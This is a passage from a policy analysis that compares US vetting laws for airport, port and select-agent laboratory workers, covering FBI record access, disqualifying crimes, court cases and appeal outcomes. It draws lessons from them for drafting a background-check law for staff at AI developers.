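2. It decides which people have a "legitimate need to handle or use" the agent.
3. It promptly sends their names to the health secretary and the Attorney General, who searches federal databases.
4. The health secretary tells the laboratory whether each person may have access.
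5. The laboratory submits the names again at least every five years for as long as those people have access.

The government decides which materials the law covers, and the laboratory decides which people need them. A parallel section on agents that threaten animals and plants uses the same "legitimate need" test. The laboratory cannot grant access on its own, but it can reduce the number of checks by seeking access for fewer people. The owners of a private laboratory must also undergo a check, as must anyone who registers in his own name.

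The escort rule is in the regulations, not the statute. It allows people without approval to clean, maintain or repair a laboratory where they might reach an agent, but only if an approved person escorts them continuously. A visiting scientist without approval may not work with the agent, even under escort. This is stricter than the port rule, which lets an escorted person do the same work as a cardholder.

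In 2022 Congress extended the training requirements to people who routinely work close to these laboratories and to administrators who oversee the work, but it did not extend the federal check to them. Teaching nearby workers how to respond to an accident costs little and does not intrude on their privacy, so the training rule can reasonably cover more people than the vetting rule.

The 2002 act did not permanently exempt scientists already working with listed agents. Its transitional provisions gave anyone who held an agent 90 days to notify the government. According to the Federal Register, the agencies added provisional approvals in November 2003 because the Justice Department needed more time to finish its checks.

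### How many people the laws cover

The FAA estimated that 1.06 million people, including existing staff, new recruits and screeners, would need processing in the first year of its rule. The Inspector General later put the number of airport employees due for a check by the end of 2002 at 750,000. Airports and airlines had processed 800,008 investigations by 23 December 2002 and still had more to do.

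Staff turnover may explain part of the difference. After the first year, the FAA expected about 275,000 people a year to need processing. Together with the first year's 1.06 million, that came to roughly 3.5 million over ten years. A cost estimate for a similar law would therefore need to include new recruits as well as workers already employed when it takes effect.

Later estimates put the airport workforce at roughly 900,000. The government initially planned for about 750,000 people to hold the port card, but around two million have held one in more recent years. The laboratory scheme is far smaller, with thousands of approved people. These later figures are approximate and do not all measure the same thing, since someone can hold a port card without currently working at a port.

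### Choosing between the three designs

**A check that the employer must arrange** suits an industry that already controls access through its own badge offices. Airports had such offices in 2001, and some told the FAA that they expected to fingerprint everyone in much less than the year allowed. The employer also knows what each person does. But a worker may need a new check for each employer. The FAA reduced this problem by letting airports share results and letting workers with no break in employment change employers without another check.

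This design can miss people who affect security from outside the boundary. TSA's working group considered the risk that someone could smuggle a bomb on board through the catering system. A cook in a kitchen outside the airport might be able to do this without a badge. The design can also cover too many people if an employer gives everyone in a department a badge when only a few need to go near aircraft.

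If badge and gate records show the same contractors under escort every week, the law is probably missing people it ought to cover. If they show that many badge holders never enter a secured area, employers are issuing too many badges. If the agency repeatedly extends coverage, as TSA did to concourse staff and then to the whole airport, that is another sign that the original boundary was too narrow, or at least that officials thought so.

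Vetting more people does not solve every insider problem. AviationPros reported that most airport workers who had passed a check could enter secure areas without a search. *America's Airports: The Threat From Within* (2017), a report by John Katko's House subcommittee, still called for better access controls against insiders. If passing a background check lets workers skip a physical search, a law that vets more people also reduces the number searched, and it could make smuggling easier for a worker with a clean record.

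**A government card for a type of place** is better when people work for many employers at many sites. A truck driver can use one card at several ports, and each terminal operator still decides whether he has a reason to enter. The card also gives workers more privacy, because the government may tell a port employer only whether it has issued the card, whereas an airport operator sees the worker's FBI record.

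The weakness of defining coverage by place is that where people work is only a rough guide to what they can do there. Suppose a refinery with a single dock marks its entire site as secure because this is easier than building an internal fence. Hundreds of people whose work does not involve ships would then need cards. If the refinery drew the boundary too tightly around the dock, it could leave out the control room that runs the pumps. A secure area that follows the property line therefore suggests that coverage is too broad. Incidents that begin just outside the secure area, or contractors who work under permanent escort, suggest that it is too narrow.

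**Individual approval tied to a registered material** is most closely connected to the danger. A laboratory does not have to vet an accountant just because he works in the same building as a microbiologist. The duty also applies at any new site that receives the material, since the recipient has to register before it can lawfully hold it. This approach works best when the government can describe the dangerous thing precisely and keep track of who has it.

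Vetting based on a list of dangerous materials fails when the list is incomplete or when a holder does not register. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety and security beyond the select agent programme, which covers only certain agents. Federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research either. Someone who works with a dangerous but unlisted pathogen at a private company may therefore face no federal check.

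Failure to register is better documented. The trade article *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites a federal notice listing at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since the regulations took effect in 2003. That is not many over two decades, but it includes only known cases. The count is still useful, and a law based on registration should require people to report such discoveries.

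A list can also be too broad. By 2010 the White House was concerned that the cost and complexity of the rules could discourage legitimate research. In Executive Order 13546, President Obama told the agencies to designate the biological agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse as Tier 1 and to consider shortening the rest of the list. He also asked for advice on extra measures to ensure that people with access to Tier 1 agents were reliable. This let the government strengthen checks where the danger was greatest without strengthening them for every agent. If laboratories gave up useful research to avoid registration, that would be a sign that the list is too long.

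The number of refusals is much weaker evidence of whether a law covers the right people. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported that it denied access to 18 individuals in 2024. That could mean most checks were unnecessary, or that people who expected to fail did not apply.

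## Giving the government legal power to search records and bar a worker

Each of the three laws lets the government search official records about private workers whom nobody suspects of a crime, and bar them from jobs that employers want to give them. The government mostly lacks these powers otherwise. Other statutes already restrict the use of the records, so a drafter has to deal with those statutes first. The limits on barring workers come mainly from court cases, most of them about suspected Communists in the 1950s and 1960s.

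### Who may receive FBI records

The FBI collects criminal records for police, prosecutors and courts. The main statute, 28 U.S.C. 534, requires the Attorney General to exchange them with authorised officials of the federal government, the states, cities and prisons, but does not list private employers. *The Attorney General's Report on Criminal History Background Checks* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006) explains that the Privacy Act also forbids the FBI to disclose a person's record without that person's consent or a statutory exception.

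Using the records for hiring therefore requires a separate law. In 1971 a federal judge held in *Menard v. Mitchell* that the FBI had no authority to send arrest records outside the federal government for employment or licensing checks. Congress restored the practice within limits the next year, in Public Law 92-544. The law allowed checks for federally chartered or insured banks, and for state and local agencies if a state statute provided for the check and the Attorney General approved the statute. The Justice Department's regulations, in 28 CFR part 20, allow the FBI to release records for employment or licensing only under Public Law 92-544 or another federal law.

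By 2006 the Attorney General had approved about 1,200 state statutes, for jobs such as day-care worker, taxi driver and private security guard. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *GAO reports on use of FBI records checks for employment purposes* gives a later figure of more than 2,800 state laws. Under the 1972 act, the record normally goes to a public agency, which decides whether the applicant is suitable. Industries that want a single national rule need a federal statute. The Attorney General's report lists 22 federal authorities, including all three laws, covering industries from nuclear power to horse racing.

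An AI company has two partial ways around this. It could ask applicants to request their own FBI records and share them. The U.S. Department of Justice confirmed that this was lawful but said few employers did it. It warned that widespread use would undermine policies against employment discrimination, because nobody screens these records for incomplete or outdated entries. The company could also persuade its state to pass a statute under the 1972 act, which would let a state agency see the FBI's criminal records. Neither route would open terrorism or counterintelligence files, which matter more if the worry is that a foreign government will recruit someone to copy model weights.

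The department itself thought the system had odd results. Some critical infrastructure jobs had no FBI check because nobody regulated them, even though they involved more trust and risk than jobs that had one. The department recommended a general law that would give private employers access to these checks in stages, with privacy safeguards. Congress has mostly kept passing separate laws for each industry, so the drafter of an AI vetting law should expect to write a new authority.

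That authority will almost certainly have to involve fingerprints. The National Crime Prevention and Privacy Compact, approved by Congress in 1998, requires fingerprints or an equally reliable form of identification for checks outside criminal justice. It binds the federal government and the states that join. In a test on about 93,000 applicants for public housing in Florida, 5.5 percent of name-only searches wrongly linked someone to a criminal record. Name searches also miss people who have records. Of the 6.9 million fingerprint checks that the FBI processed in 1997, about 600,000 matched a record, and about 70,000 of those records were under a different name from the one the applicant had given. The Attorney General's report also estimated that name searches would have missed 807,000 records that year, which must be wrong because it exceeds the total number of matches.

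### The words that opened other records

A criminal history check finds people whom the police have arrested. To find people whom the FBI or an intelligence agency only suspects, the government needs legal authority to search other files, and Congress worded that authority differently in each law.

| | Airports | Ports | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must search | The statute does not say, except that the Attorney General handles fingerprints | The Attorney General, at the department's request | The Attorney General |
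| Records | Law enforcement databases; records of other government and international agencies | Criminal, immigration and international databases; other national security information that the Attorney General identifies | Criminal, immigration, national security and other federal electronic databases |
| Limit on the search | As far as TSA finds practicable | Relevant or appropriate databases | Only to find out whether the person falls into a listed category |
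| Effect of a match that is not a conviction | None stated; TSA may add grounds for refusal | Refusal if the person poses a terrorism security risk or is deportable | Refusal for a restricted person; otherwise officials decide |

The airport clause is the loosest, because it relies on agencies agreeing to hand over their files. Section 138 of the 2001 act added a search of "available law enforcement data bases" and other agencies' files to the existing sentence on criminal history checks. It also required all federal agencies to cooperate with TSA, but only in collecting and submitting fingerprints. Elsewhere in the act, Congress told the head of TSA to make agreements with other agencies to share data on people who might threaten transport or national security.

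The U.S. Code makes a listed conviction disqualifying but sets no consequence for a match on a terrorist watchlist. A separate sentence lets TSA fill that gap by specifying "other factors" that disqualify a person. Without that sentence, TSA could have found a suspected terrorist in its search and had no clear power under this section to keep him out.

For the port law, Congress copied most of the clause it had written a year earlier for drivers who carry hazardous materials. That clause covered criminal records, immigration status and international databases. The port version added any other national security information that the Attorney General identified for this purpose. This power is wide, but the law limits how the government may use the results. It may use its grounds for refusing a card only to make decisions about cards, although it may share them with law enforcement agencies.

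The laboratory law is the best model for a drafter worried about spying. It orders the Attorney General to search records, and it permits the search "for the sole purpose" of finding out whether a person belongs to a listed category. One category is people reasonably suspected of being agents of a foreign power. The port law's grounds for refusal concern terrorism, certain felonies and immigration status. The airport law bars people convicted of espionage, but an active spy would rarely have such a conviction.

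### One applicant's data, from fingerprint to decision

*Transportation Security* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the government vetted applicants for a port card. An applicant, such as a crane operator, went to an enrolment centre, paid a fee, and gave his name, address, photograph and fingerprints. TSA sent the prints to the FBI, which compared them with its criminal records. If it found a match, the FBI returned his record of arrests and charges, known as a rap sheet. TSA also checked his details against the federal database of known and suspected terrorists, and against an immigration database to see whether he was eligible.

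If the applicant was a US-born citizen and nothing came up, the computer could approve him without anyone reading the file. Otherwise the file went to TSA's adjudication centre in Herndon, Virginia, where a reviewer compared his criminal record with the list of disqualifying crimes. Of the 937,933 people who enrolled for port, airport and hazardous-materials checks between July 2010 and June 2011, 396,514 had something on file that a person needed to review. If the reviewer found a disqualifying entry, TSA sent the applicant a provisional finding that he was a threat, which he could dispute. If not, he got his card. The terminal only had to check that the card was genuine and that he was entitled to enter.

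In July 2011, 38 of the 53 reviewers were contractors. Federal employees reviewed every potentially disqualifying case and issued the provisional findings. Six years after the centre opened, TSA was still studying whether the contractors were doing work that only federal employees should do. A statute would settle that question at the start if it named the deciding official and specified which steps that official could delegate.

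TSA also saw less of the FBI's files than a police department would. The Compact separates criminal justice uses from other uses, which it defines to include "employment suitability, licensing determinations, immigration and naturalization matters, and national security clearances". The FBI concluded that TSA's checks counted as other uses and that it could not legally offer more. TSA argued that its checks were unlike ordinary hiring checks because its job was to prevent attacks. The FBI's reading seems stronger, because a definition that covers national security clearances is hard to read as excluding a security check on a dock worker. The FBI also pointed out that a looser reading would break an agreement with the 29 states that had joined the Compact.

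Because of this limit, some applicants who had never been convicted may have had to prove it themselves. About half the arrest records in the FBI's index did not show how the case ended, according to the Attorney General's 2006 report, and the states often had the missing information. TSA estimated that it had issued 62,000 provisional findings of threat by November 2010, and that about 23,560 of them lacked the outcome of the criminal case. It believed that fuller access would have resolved many of these. The FBI was working on a technical fix to bring in more state records, but a study of the fix suggested that it would add information for only about 15 percent of TSA's applicants.

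The Compact also made it difficult to keep monitoring someone after the first check. TSA had to submit fingerprints and pay the FBI $17.25 each time it wanted a new criminal history search, so it searched again only when a card came up for renewal, normally after five years. In between, it checked names against federal lists of wanted people, which did not include state warrants. The FBI has since launched Rap Back, a service that notifies an authorised agency when someone it has already checked is later arrested. Rap Back works only if the FBI keeps the fingerprints, and the Attorney General's report recommended that Congress set statutory limits on keeping them.

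Airports collected workers' fingerprints, and TSA sent back the criminal records for the airports to judge. TSA ran the terrorism and immigration checks itself and told the airport to revoke a worker's badge if it found a threat. In laboratories, scientists filled in form FD-961 and sent it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. The CDC's Select Agent Program said in 2004 that owners of accredited universities did not need a check, but everyone there with access to select agents did.

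States could add their own requirements. Of 17 ports GAO contacted, 11 had extra rules, and three of these ran another criminal history check. TSA had decided in its regulations not to override such rules, since a port authority might want to keep out drug smugglers as well as terrorists. Frontier developers are concentrated in a few states, so an AI law should specify whether those states may add checks.

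### Port screening in the 1950s

The government once tried to vet port workers and seamen under a statute that did not mention vetting. In August 1950, six weeks after the Korean War began, Congress passed the Magnuson Act, which let the President issue rules to protect ships, harbours and waterfront facilities from "sabotage or other subversive acts". In October, President Truman used this power to have the Coast Guard screen merchant seamen and many dockworkers.

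A seaman could sail, and a dock worker could enter a restricted pier, only if the head of the Coast Guard was satisfied that his character and habits made him safe to admit. The Coast Guard often gave the men it rejected little explanation beyond saying that it was not satisfied. They could appeal to a board, but they did not learn who had accused them or exactly what the accuser had said. ILWU members were among those who lost work, which may help explain why the union worked so hard for due process when Congress wrote the port law in 2002.

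A group of seamen sued, and in *Parker v. Lester* (1955) the federal appeals court for the West Coast ruled for them. The government argued that it would lose its informants if it had to identify them. The court accepted that the government needed to protect ships, but held that the government could not take away a man's occupation on secret accusations that he had no fair chance to answer. The court rejected the screening procedure but left the Magnuson Act in force. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and the Coast Guard revised its rules in 1956.

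The programme's weak statutory basis was decisive in *Schneider v. Smith* (1968). Herbert Schneider, a marine engineer, wanted the Coast Guard's approval to work on merchant ships. The Coast Guard asked him about his past political associations and his attitude to the American form of government, and stopped processing his application after he refused to answer some of the questions. The Supreme Court observed that the Magnuson Act gave the President no express authority to screen merchant seamen. It read the Act's words about sabotage and subversive acts narrowly, to cover what people did but not what they believed, read or joined, because a wider reading would raise First Amendment problems.

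The programme ran for 18 years before the Supreme Court decided that Congress had not authorised these questions. The government could start quickly, which mattered in 1950, but it kept losing in court on points that a few more sentences in the statute might have covered. The 2002 port law is much more explicit. It creates the card, names the grounds for refusal and lists the records the government may search. A president who vetted AI lab staff under a general power to protect national security would be closer to Truman's position in 1950.

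### Other limits on barring a private worker

The Supreme Court had already required explicit authority in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and general manager of a private company that made equipment for the armed forces. The company's contracts required it to keep out people without security clearances. When defence officials revoked Greene's clearance over alleged Communist associations, the company dismissed him, and he could not find other work in his field. He had hearings but could not see much of the evidence against him or question the people who had supplied it.

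The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene without deciding whether the Constitution entitled him to see the evidence. It held that officials could not take his job by such a procedure unless the President or Congress had explicitly authorised it. President Eisenhower issued an executive order in 1960 that set out procedures for clearances in private industry, with exceptions for some confidential sources. If Congress wants the government to rely on secret evidence against an AI researcher, it therefore has to authorise that explicitly in the law. The laboratory law does so, which answers the objection in *Greene*, but a researcher could still argue, as the seamen did in *Parker*, that the procedure itself is unconstitutional.

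Two years after *Greene*, the government won a similar case about its own premises. Rachel Brawner was a cook for a private company that ran a cafeteria at the Naval Gun Factory in Washington. Officials there withdrew her badge on security grounds without a hearing. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the commanding officer had authority to exclude her and that excluding her did not violate the Constitution. The Court gave weight to the commander's traditional control over a military base and to her ability to work as a cook elsewhere. An AI lab is private property, and a researcher barred from every frontier developer would be shut out of much of his profession, so his case would look more like Greene's.

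The government's strong legal position on security clearances does not extend to AI labs either. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court described the President's authority over classified information in broad terms and refused to let a federal employment board second-guess the denial of a clearance. A study by Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress, described in Aftergood's *A Critical Look at Navy v. Egan* (2009), found that people had often misunderstood the case. Even the broadest reading of it would not cover model weights as long as they are unclassified. Apart from what export controls and federal contracts already allow, the government needs an act of Congress to bar a private employee from his company's own unclassified work.

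Even an explicit act of Congress can be unconstitutional. *United States v. Robel* (1967) concerned a 1950 law that made it a crime for members of certain Communist organisations to work in any "defense facility". Eugene Robel had been a machinist at a Seattle shipyard for about ten years when the Defense Secretary designated the yard a defense facility. Prosecutors charged him with staying in his job while a member of the Communist Party. The Supreme Court held that the law violated the right of association because it covered all members, including inactive ones and those who rejected the party's unlawful aims, and every job in the yard, sensitive or not.

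The Court added that Congress could keep likely spies and saboteurs out of sensitive positions with a narrower law. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, objected that Congress had given the Defense Secretary no meaningful standards for deciding which sites to list. The laboratory law avoids most of these problems because it applies only to people with access to listed agents and requires "knowing involvement" with a violent organisation. An AI law that barred anyone with past links to a foreign political party from every job at a frontier developer would have the same faults as the 1950 law. It would bar naturalised citizens as well as many foreign nationals, so its supporters could not defend it just by arguing that foreign nationals have weaker protection in some areas of immigration and security law.

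*NASA v. Nelson* (2011) dealt with the questions an investigator may ask. The plaintiffs were 28 scientists, engineers and other staff employed by the California Institute of Technology at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which NASA owns. Most contract staff there had never had a government background check until a 2004 presidential directive led NASA to require one for their badges. Staff had to report on a form any illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment or counselling for it. The government also sent their references and former landlords a questionnaire with open questions about the employee's honesty, finances and mental stability.

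All eight justices who took part sided with NASA. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information. It found the questions reasonable for an employer and relied on the Privacy Act's limits on who could see the answers. A vetting law that requires intrusive questions is therefore fairly safe if it also restricts disclosure. However, the Court stressed that the government was managing its own operations at the laboratory. At an AI company, the government would be regulating someone else's employees, and a court might expect the questions to relate more closely to the danger.

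### The powers that the text must grant

A vetting statute for private workers needs at least these provisions:

1. **A definition of who needs approval.** The text should identify the sensitive access and give the agency standards for adding sites or jobs.
2. **A duty to submit names and fingerprints.** The employer must send them in, and the agency must be able to refuse anyone who does not provide them.
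3. **Authority for the FBI check.** The text should authorise the FBI to release criminal history records for this purpose and name who receives them. If Congress wants the agency to see what the police can see, it has to deal with the Compact expressly.
4. **An order to search other records.** The law should name the types of database, including counter-intelligence files if spying is the concern, and require the agencies that hold them to respond.
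5. **Authority to keep checking.** This includes keeping fingerprints, with a date for deleting them after the person leaves.
6. **A named official who decides, and grounds for the decision.** Every kind of match that the search can produce needs a stated consequence, even if that is only a discretion to refuse. The grounds should concern conduct or knowing involvement.
7. **A ban on access without approval.** The ban should bind the employer and cover existing staff. The agency needs power to inspect, to order immediate removal and to impose penalties.
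8. **A procedure for people whom the government refuses.** If officials may withhold evidence, the statute has to say so and say who reviews it.
9. **Limits on use and disclosure.** The employer may need to know only whether the person has approval.
10. **Power to make regulations and charge fees,** with a clear statement of whether states may add checks of their own.

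## Deciding what disqualifies a worker and how the decision can be contested

The three laws bar people on different grounds. The airport law relies mainly on a list of crimes and ignores convictions more than ten years old. The port law has two lists of felonies, one with a time limit and one without, and also lets officials refuse anyone they consider a terrorism risk. The laboratory law bars almost anyone ever convicted of a felony. It also lets officials refuse people whom a federal agency only suspects, including suspected agents of a foreign power. Port workers have the most ways to contest a refusal, and airport workers the fewest.

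### Airports: a list of crimes and a ten-year limit

Section 44936 of the U.S. Code groups the disqualifying crimes under 15 headings. Some concern aviation, such as hijacking or forging aircraft certificates. Others are crimes of violence or disloyalty, such as murder, kidnapping, espionage and treason. The rest are mostly ordinary felonies, including burglary, theft, fraud and bribery. TSA may count any other felony it thinks shows a "propensity for placing contraband aboard an aircraft in return for money".

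Some lesser crimes also disqualify airport workers. The National Employment Law Project pointed out that a misdemeanour conviction for unlawfully possessing a weapon is enough, and that the weapon can be a knife, brass knuckles or mace. Felony drug possession is disqualifying too. TSA dropped simple possession from its rules for drivers who carry hazardous materials, because it generally involves neither violence nor a pattern of deception. TSA could do this because it had written the drivers' list itself, while Congress had written the airport list.

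The statute counts the ten-year period for disqualifying convictions back from the date of the investigation. But TSA's rule, as reproduced in Fly Birmingham's *Disqualifying criminal offenses*, counts back from the date the worker applies for access and also covers any conviction while the worker has it. If the investigation starts months after the application, the two methods can give different results for the same person, so a new statute should name one date.

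The limit applies to every crime on the list, however serious, so someone with an 11-year-old conviction for espionage would pass the criminal history check. TSA might still stop him through its separate security threat assessment, or by using its power to specify "other factors" that disqualify people. Congress set a stricter standard only for screeners. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code requires TSA to have procedures to ensure that nobody who "presents a threat to national security" works as a screener.

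### Ports: two lists and an open-ended ground

The 2002 port law had no list of crimes, only the limits of seven years from conviction and five from release. TSA then wrote lists into its rules, and in 2007 Congress put lists into the statute. The current text in the U.S. Code has four kinds of ground:

- **Permanent disqualification.** These felonies count however old they are. They include espionage, treason, terrorism, murder, crimes involving explosives, and bomb threats against public places or infrastructure.
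- **Disqualification for a limited time.** These felonies count for seven years after conviction or five years after release from prison, whichever ends later. They include robbery, arson, smuggling, bribery, fraud, weapons offences and drug distribution.
- **An open case.** An applicant who is wanted or under indictment for a felony on the permanent list cannot have a card until the case is over.
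- **Other risks.** The government may refuse someone whom immigration law would allow it to deport or turn away at the border, or who "otherwise poses a terrorism security risk".

The 2007 lists made the law more predictable but also harsher in one respect. Under the original text, even a murder conviction no longer automatically disqualified a worker once both periods had passed, although officials could still find that the person posed a terrorism risk. But Congress also specified that welfare fraud and passing bad checks do not count as crimes of dishonesty, which addressed the complaint Larry Willis had made for the transport unions in 2006.

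The department may change the time-limited list by regulation, but only Congress can change the permanent one. Neither list restricts the last ground. The section does not define a terrorism security risk or set a standard of evidence for deciding that a worker poses one.

### Laboratories: restricted persons and suspects

The laboratory law uses the criminal law's definition of a restricted person. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* gives the current categories, which cover anyone who:

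- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- has a conviction for such a crime, from any court and at any time;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- unlawfully uses a controlled drug;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has been committed to a mental institution, or found by a court or similar body to be what the law calls a "mental defective";
- is a national of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless he is a permanent resident, or acts for such a country's government;
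- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation.

In December 2004, Congress added the last category and the part about acting for a listed government, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces customs and trade law.

Most of these categories match those in gun law and have little to do with pathogens. A scientist convicted of tax evasion 25 years ago is a restricted person even if the judge gave him probation, because the restriction depends on the longest sentence the crime could carry. A scientist whom a court committed to a psychiatric hospital at 19 is still a restricted person at 45.

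The U.S. Code also adds people whom any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency "reasonably" suspects of committing a federal crime of terrorism, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or other violent organisation, or being an agent of a foreign power.

The foreign-agent ground is the closest any of the three laws comes to barring an active spy. It takes its definition from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes. That definition covers, among others, people who knowingly gather intelligence in secret for a foreign power in ways that break or may break US criminal law. Foreign powers include foreign governments and organisations they direct and control, but not ordinary foreign companies. An AI lab employee who planned to sell model weights to a private competitor abroad would therefore probably fall outside this ground, and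 a drafter who wanted to cover him would need different wording.

Officials need not refuse someone who matches one of these three grounds, and may limit his access instead. The regulations also let officials refuse someone if they decide this is necessary to protect public health, animals or plants. An approval lasts up to three years, although the statute allows five. The program can cancel an approval earlier if it receives new information.

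### Fixed lists and official discretion

A fixed list is easier on applicants. A baggage handler can check his record against the airport list and know roughly whether he will pass before he gives up another job. He can't do that with a standard like "otherwise poses a terrorism security risk". Lists also make officials treat similar people alike, whereas a reviewer who has to decide whether a burglary matters may be tougher on one applicant than on another.

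A list of disqualifying convictions cannot exclude a spy who has never been caught. A law that lets officials disqualify workers on suspicion can exclude him only if some agency already suspects him.

The two methods also produce different mistakes. With a list, the record may be wrong or incomplete, which court papers can usually fix. An accurate record can also disqualify someone who is not a threat, such as a dockworker who sold drugs at 22 and has worked quietly for the six years since, and only a waiver can help him. Mistakes about suspicion are harder to correct because the applicant may never see the evidence. He cannot easily prove that he is not an agent of China if he does not know which meeting or payment made the FBI think he is one.

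Federal files are unlikely to show some of the most useful facts about a researcher, such as that he has come to hate his employer, owes money to a friend, or has a brother abroad whom the security police have started to visit. The government recognised this problem in President Obama's 2010 order, and laboratories with Tier 1 agents now run suitability programmes, in which they continually assess their own staff. These programmes can pick up what a records search misses, but they depend on the opinions of managers and colleagues, so an unpopular employee may have reason to fear them.

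For AI labs, combining a short list of serious crimes with a foreign-agent ground like the laboratory law's seems better than copying any of the three laws whole. The full list of restricted persons would exclude people for reasons unrelated to stealing weights. A general "security risk" ground would cover the right people, but also anyone an official distrusted.

### From notice to court review

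A worker can contest a refusal only if he knows about it. The port law requires notice, and TSA sends a letter with its initial finding. For laboratory workers, the health secretary must promptly tell both the laboratory and the individual. The airport section does not require a federal letter about a conviction. The worker still gets a copy of his FBI record, as he did under the 1990 act, and learns anything else about the refusal from his employer or the airport.

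He can then correct the record. This is the only remedy the airport section offers, so a worker whose conviction is real and recent enough to disqualify him has no recourse under it. At ports, workers correct the record through the appeal itself. For example, someone whose rap sheet shows a felony charge that prosecutors dropped sends TSA the court papers.

The port statute requires the appeals process to include an "opportunity for a hearing". A scientist denied access to select agents has 180 days to appeal in writing and must state the factual basis for his appeal. The Federal Select Agent Program treats him as restricted until it decides, so he may not touch a select agent even if the FBI has confused him with someone else.

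A port worker who admits the conviction can ask for a waiver, even if the crime was murder. The department must consider the circumstances of the crime, any restitution, any state or federal remedies, and anything else that suggests he is not a terrorism risk. It must also grant a waiver if his employer sets up alternative security arrangements that the department finds acceptable.

In 2006 Congress added a review for people when the department refuses them a waiver. An administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch, examines the record and decides whether substantial evidence supports the refusal. If the evidence is classified, the judge sees it in private and the worker can get an unclassified summary. A worker who loses may apply again with substantial new evidence.

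The waiver clause also shows how easily amendments can go wrong. In October 2006 Congress limited waivers to certain grounds for disqualification, which it cited by paragraph letter. In 2007 it rewrote those paragraphs but did not update the letters in the waiver clause. The text now appears to allow waivers for workers disqualified on immigration grounds, which the 2006 version probably excluded. Naming the grounds in words would be safer.

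Restricted persons cannot get a waiver for access to select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Acceptable Conditions for Allowing a “Restricted Person” Access* (2017) does let a laboratory admit one to the room if it first locks up or removes every agent, an approved colleague stays with the person throughout, and the laboratory's responsible official has agreed in advance. This might help an electrician, but not a microbiologist who needs to grow the bacteria.

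Of the three laws, only the laboratory law sets out in detail what happens in court. If the judge thinks the scientist should be able to respond to some of the government's secret evidence, the government may black out sensitive details or offer a summary, and it can immediately appeal an order to disclose. The port and airport sections contain no provisions on ordinary courts, so those workers must rely on general administrative law.

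Port employers learn only whether a worker has a card, while airports see the worker's FBI record. Laboratories learn something in between. The government tells a laboratory whether it has granted or denied a worker access, and the statute does not require it to give the reason. But a laboratory that knows the program mostly refuses restricted persons could guess that the reason was a conviction, a psychiatric commitment or immigration status. Because airports see the record itself, TSA's regulations have to limit who else sees it and prevent its use for other purposes. AI companies would not need the record if a federal agency made the decision, so the port rule would be the better one to copy.

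### Why port workers got a waiver and airport workers did not

Part of the reason is that unions bargained for a waiver in the port bill, while nobody did the same in the aviation bill, which Congress passed much faster.

The older design of the airport check also mattered. According to the Federal Register, the commission behind the 1990 act wanted a list of crimes that airport operators could apply themselves. An airport manager can check a criminal record against a list, but he is much less able to judge whether a convicted robber has reformed, and he may take the blame for an attack if he guesses wrong. At ports a federal agency issues the card, so it was natural to let that agency make exceptions.

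TSA's airport regulations "did not adopt" a waiver, as the National Employment Law Project put it, but TSA probably had little choice. The airport statute forbids an employer to give a job it covers to someone with a listed conviction from the past ten years. Its one exception lets TSA approve other security arrangements for someone who has not been investigated, and it is unclear whether this would help someone who has already failed. The law on drivers who carry hazardous materials was looser and had left TSA free to grant them waivers.

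If Congress wants AI lab staff to be able to ask for waivers, it should say so in the statute. Otherwise, a fixed list of disqualifications may prevent the agency from making exceptions even when it wants to.

### What happened when port workers challenged refusals

The best evidence on these remedies comes from the first two years of the port card. *A Scorecard on the Post-9/11 Port Worker Background Checks* (Emsellem, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2009) combined TSA's national totals with the files of workers whom the National Employment Law Project had helped. The project campaigns for workers with criminal records and wanted faster decisions, so it had an interest in the results. TSA's totals are less open to that objection.

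| TSA's national figures, mid-2009 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People who had enrolled | At least 1,250,000 |
| Initial findings against the worker | 54,000 |
| Initial findings that became final because the worker did not respond | 13,148 |
| Appeals filed | 27,000 |
| Appeals granted | 22,000 |
| Waivers requested | 4,000 |
| Waivers granted | 2,000 |
| Appeals and waivers still pending | 7,000 |
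| Appeals or waivers refused | 241 |

TSA had thus ruled against about 4 percent of applicants at first, then reversed itself on appeal in about 40 percent of those cases, which is a poor record for the first stage. The rounded figures do not account for about 10,000 initial findings, some of which may have involved workers who were still within the 60 days they had to respond.

Emsellem and colleagues reported that TSA granted "nearly 100 percent" of waiver requests. TSA did not say how many of its 241 refusals were for waivers rather than appeals, so they also calculated a worst case in which all were for waivers, which gave a success rate of over 94 percent. This calculation counts the 2,000 undecided requests as successes. Without them, the worst-case rate is about 89 percent. Under either calculation, most people with a disqualifying felony who asked for a waiver and got an answer were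 allowed to work.

The outcome for the 13,148 workers who never responded is harder to estimate. Emsellem and colleagues thought many of them would have won, and asked TSA to reopen their cases. Some surely would have won, since the letters were in English and many cases depended on immigration papers. But workers who knew their convictions were recent and serious had less reason to try, so the success rate among those who did challenge probably overstates how many of the rest would have won.

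In the project's files on more than 450 workers it helped, TSA took an average of 112 days to send an initial denial, though the agency had expected to answer within 30. Workers who eventually got a card after a denial waited 211 days in all. Those whose ports began to enforce the rule before their cards arrived were out of work for an average of 69 days. In about a tenth of the challenges, TSA asked for more information, on average 80 days after the worker filed.

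Many of the denials rested on simple errors. TSA denied Hector Rivera, a boilermaker in Baltimore, a card over a misdemeanour conviction for breach of the peace in 1980, 28 years earlier. He sent TSA the court documents in January 2009 and got his card in April, after his family had struggled for months to pay the mortgage. William Ericson, a Seattle longshoreman, was denied over a 2004 arrest for forgery, though prosecutors never charged him. By July 2009 he had been out of work for six months and expected to lose his home.

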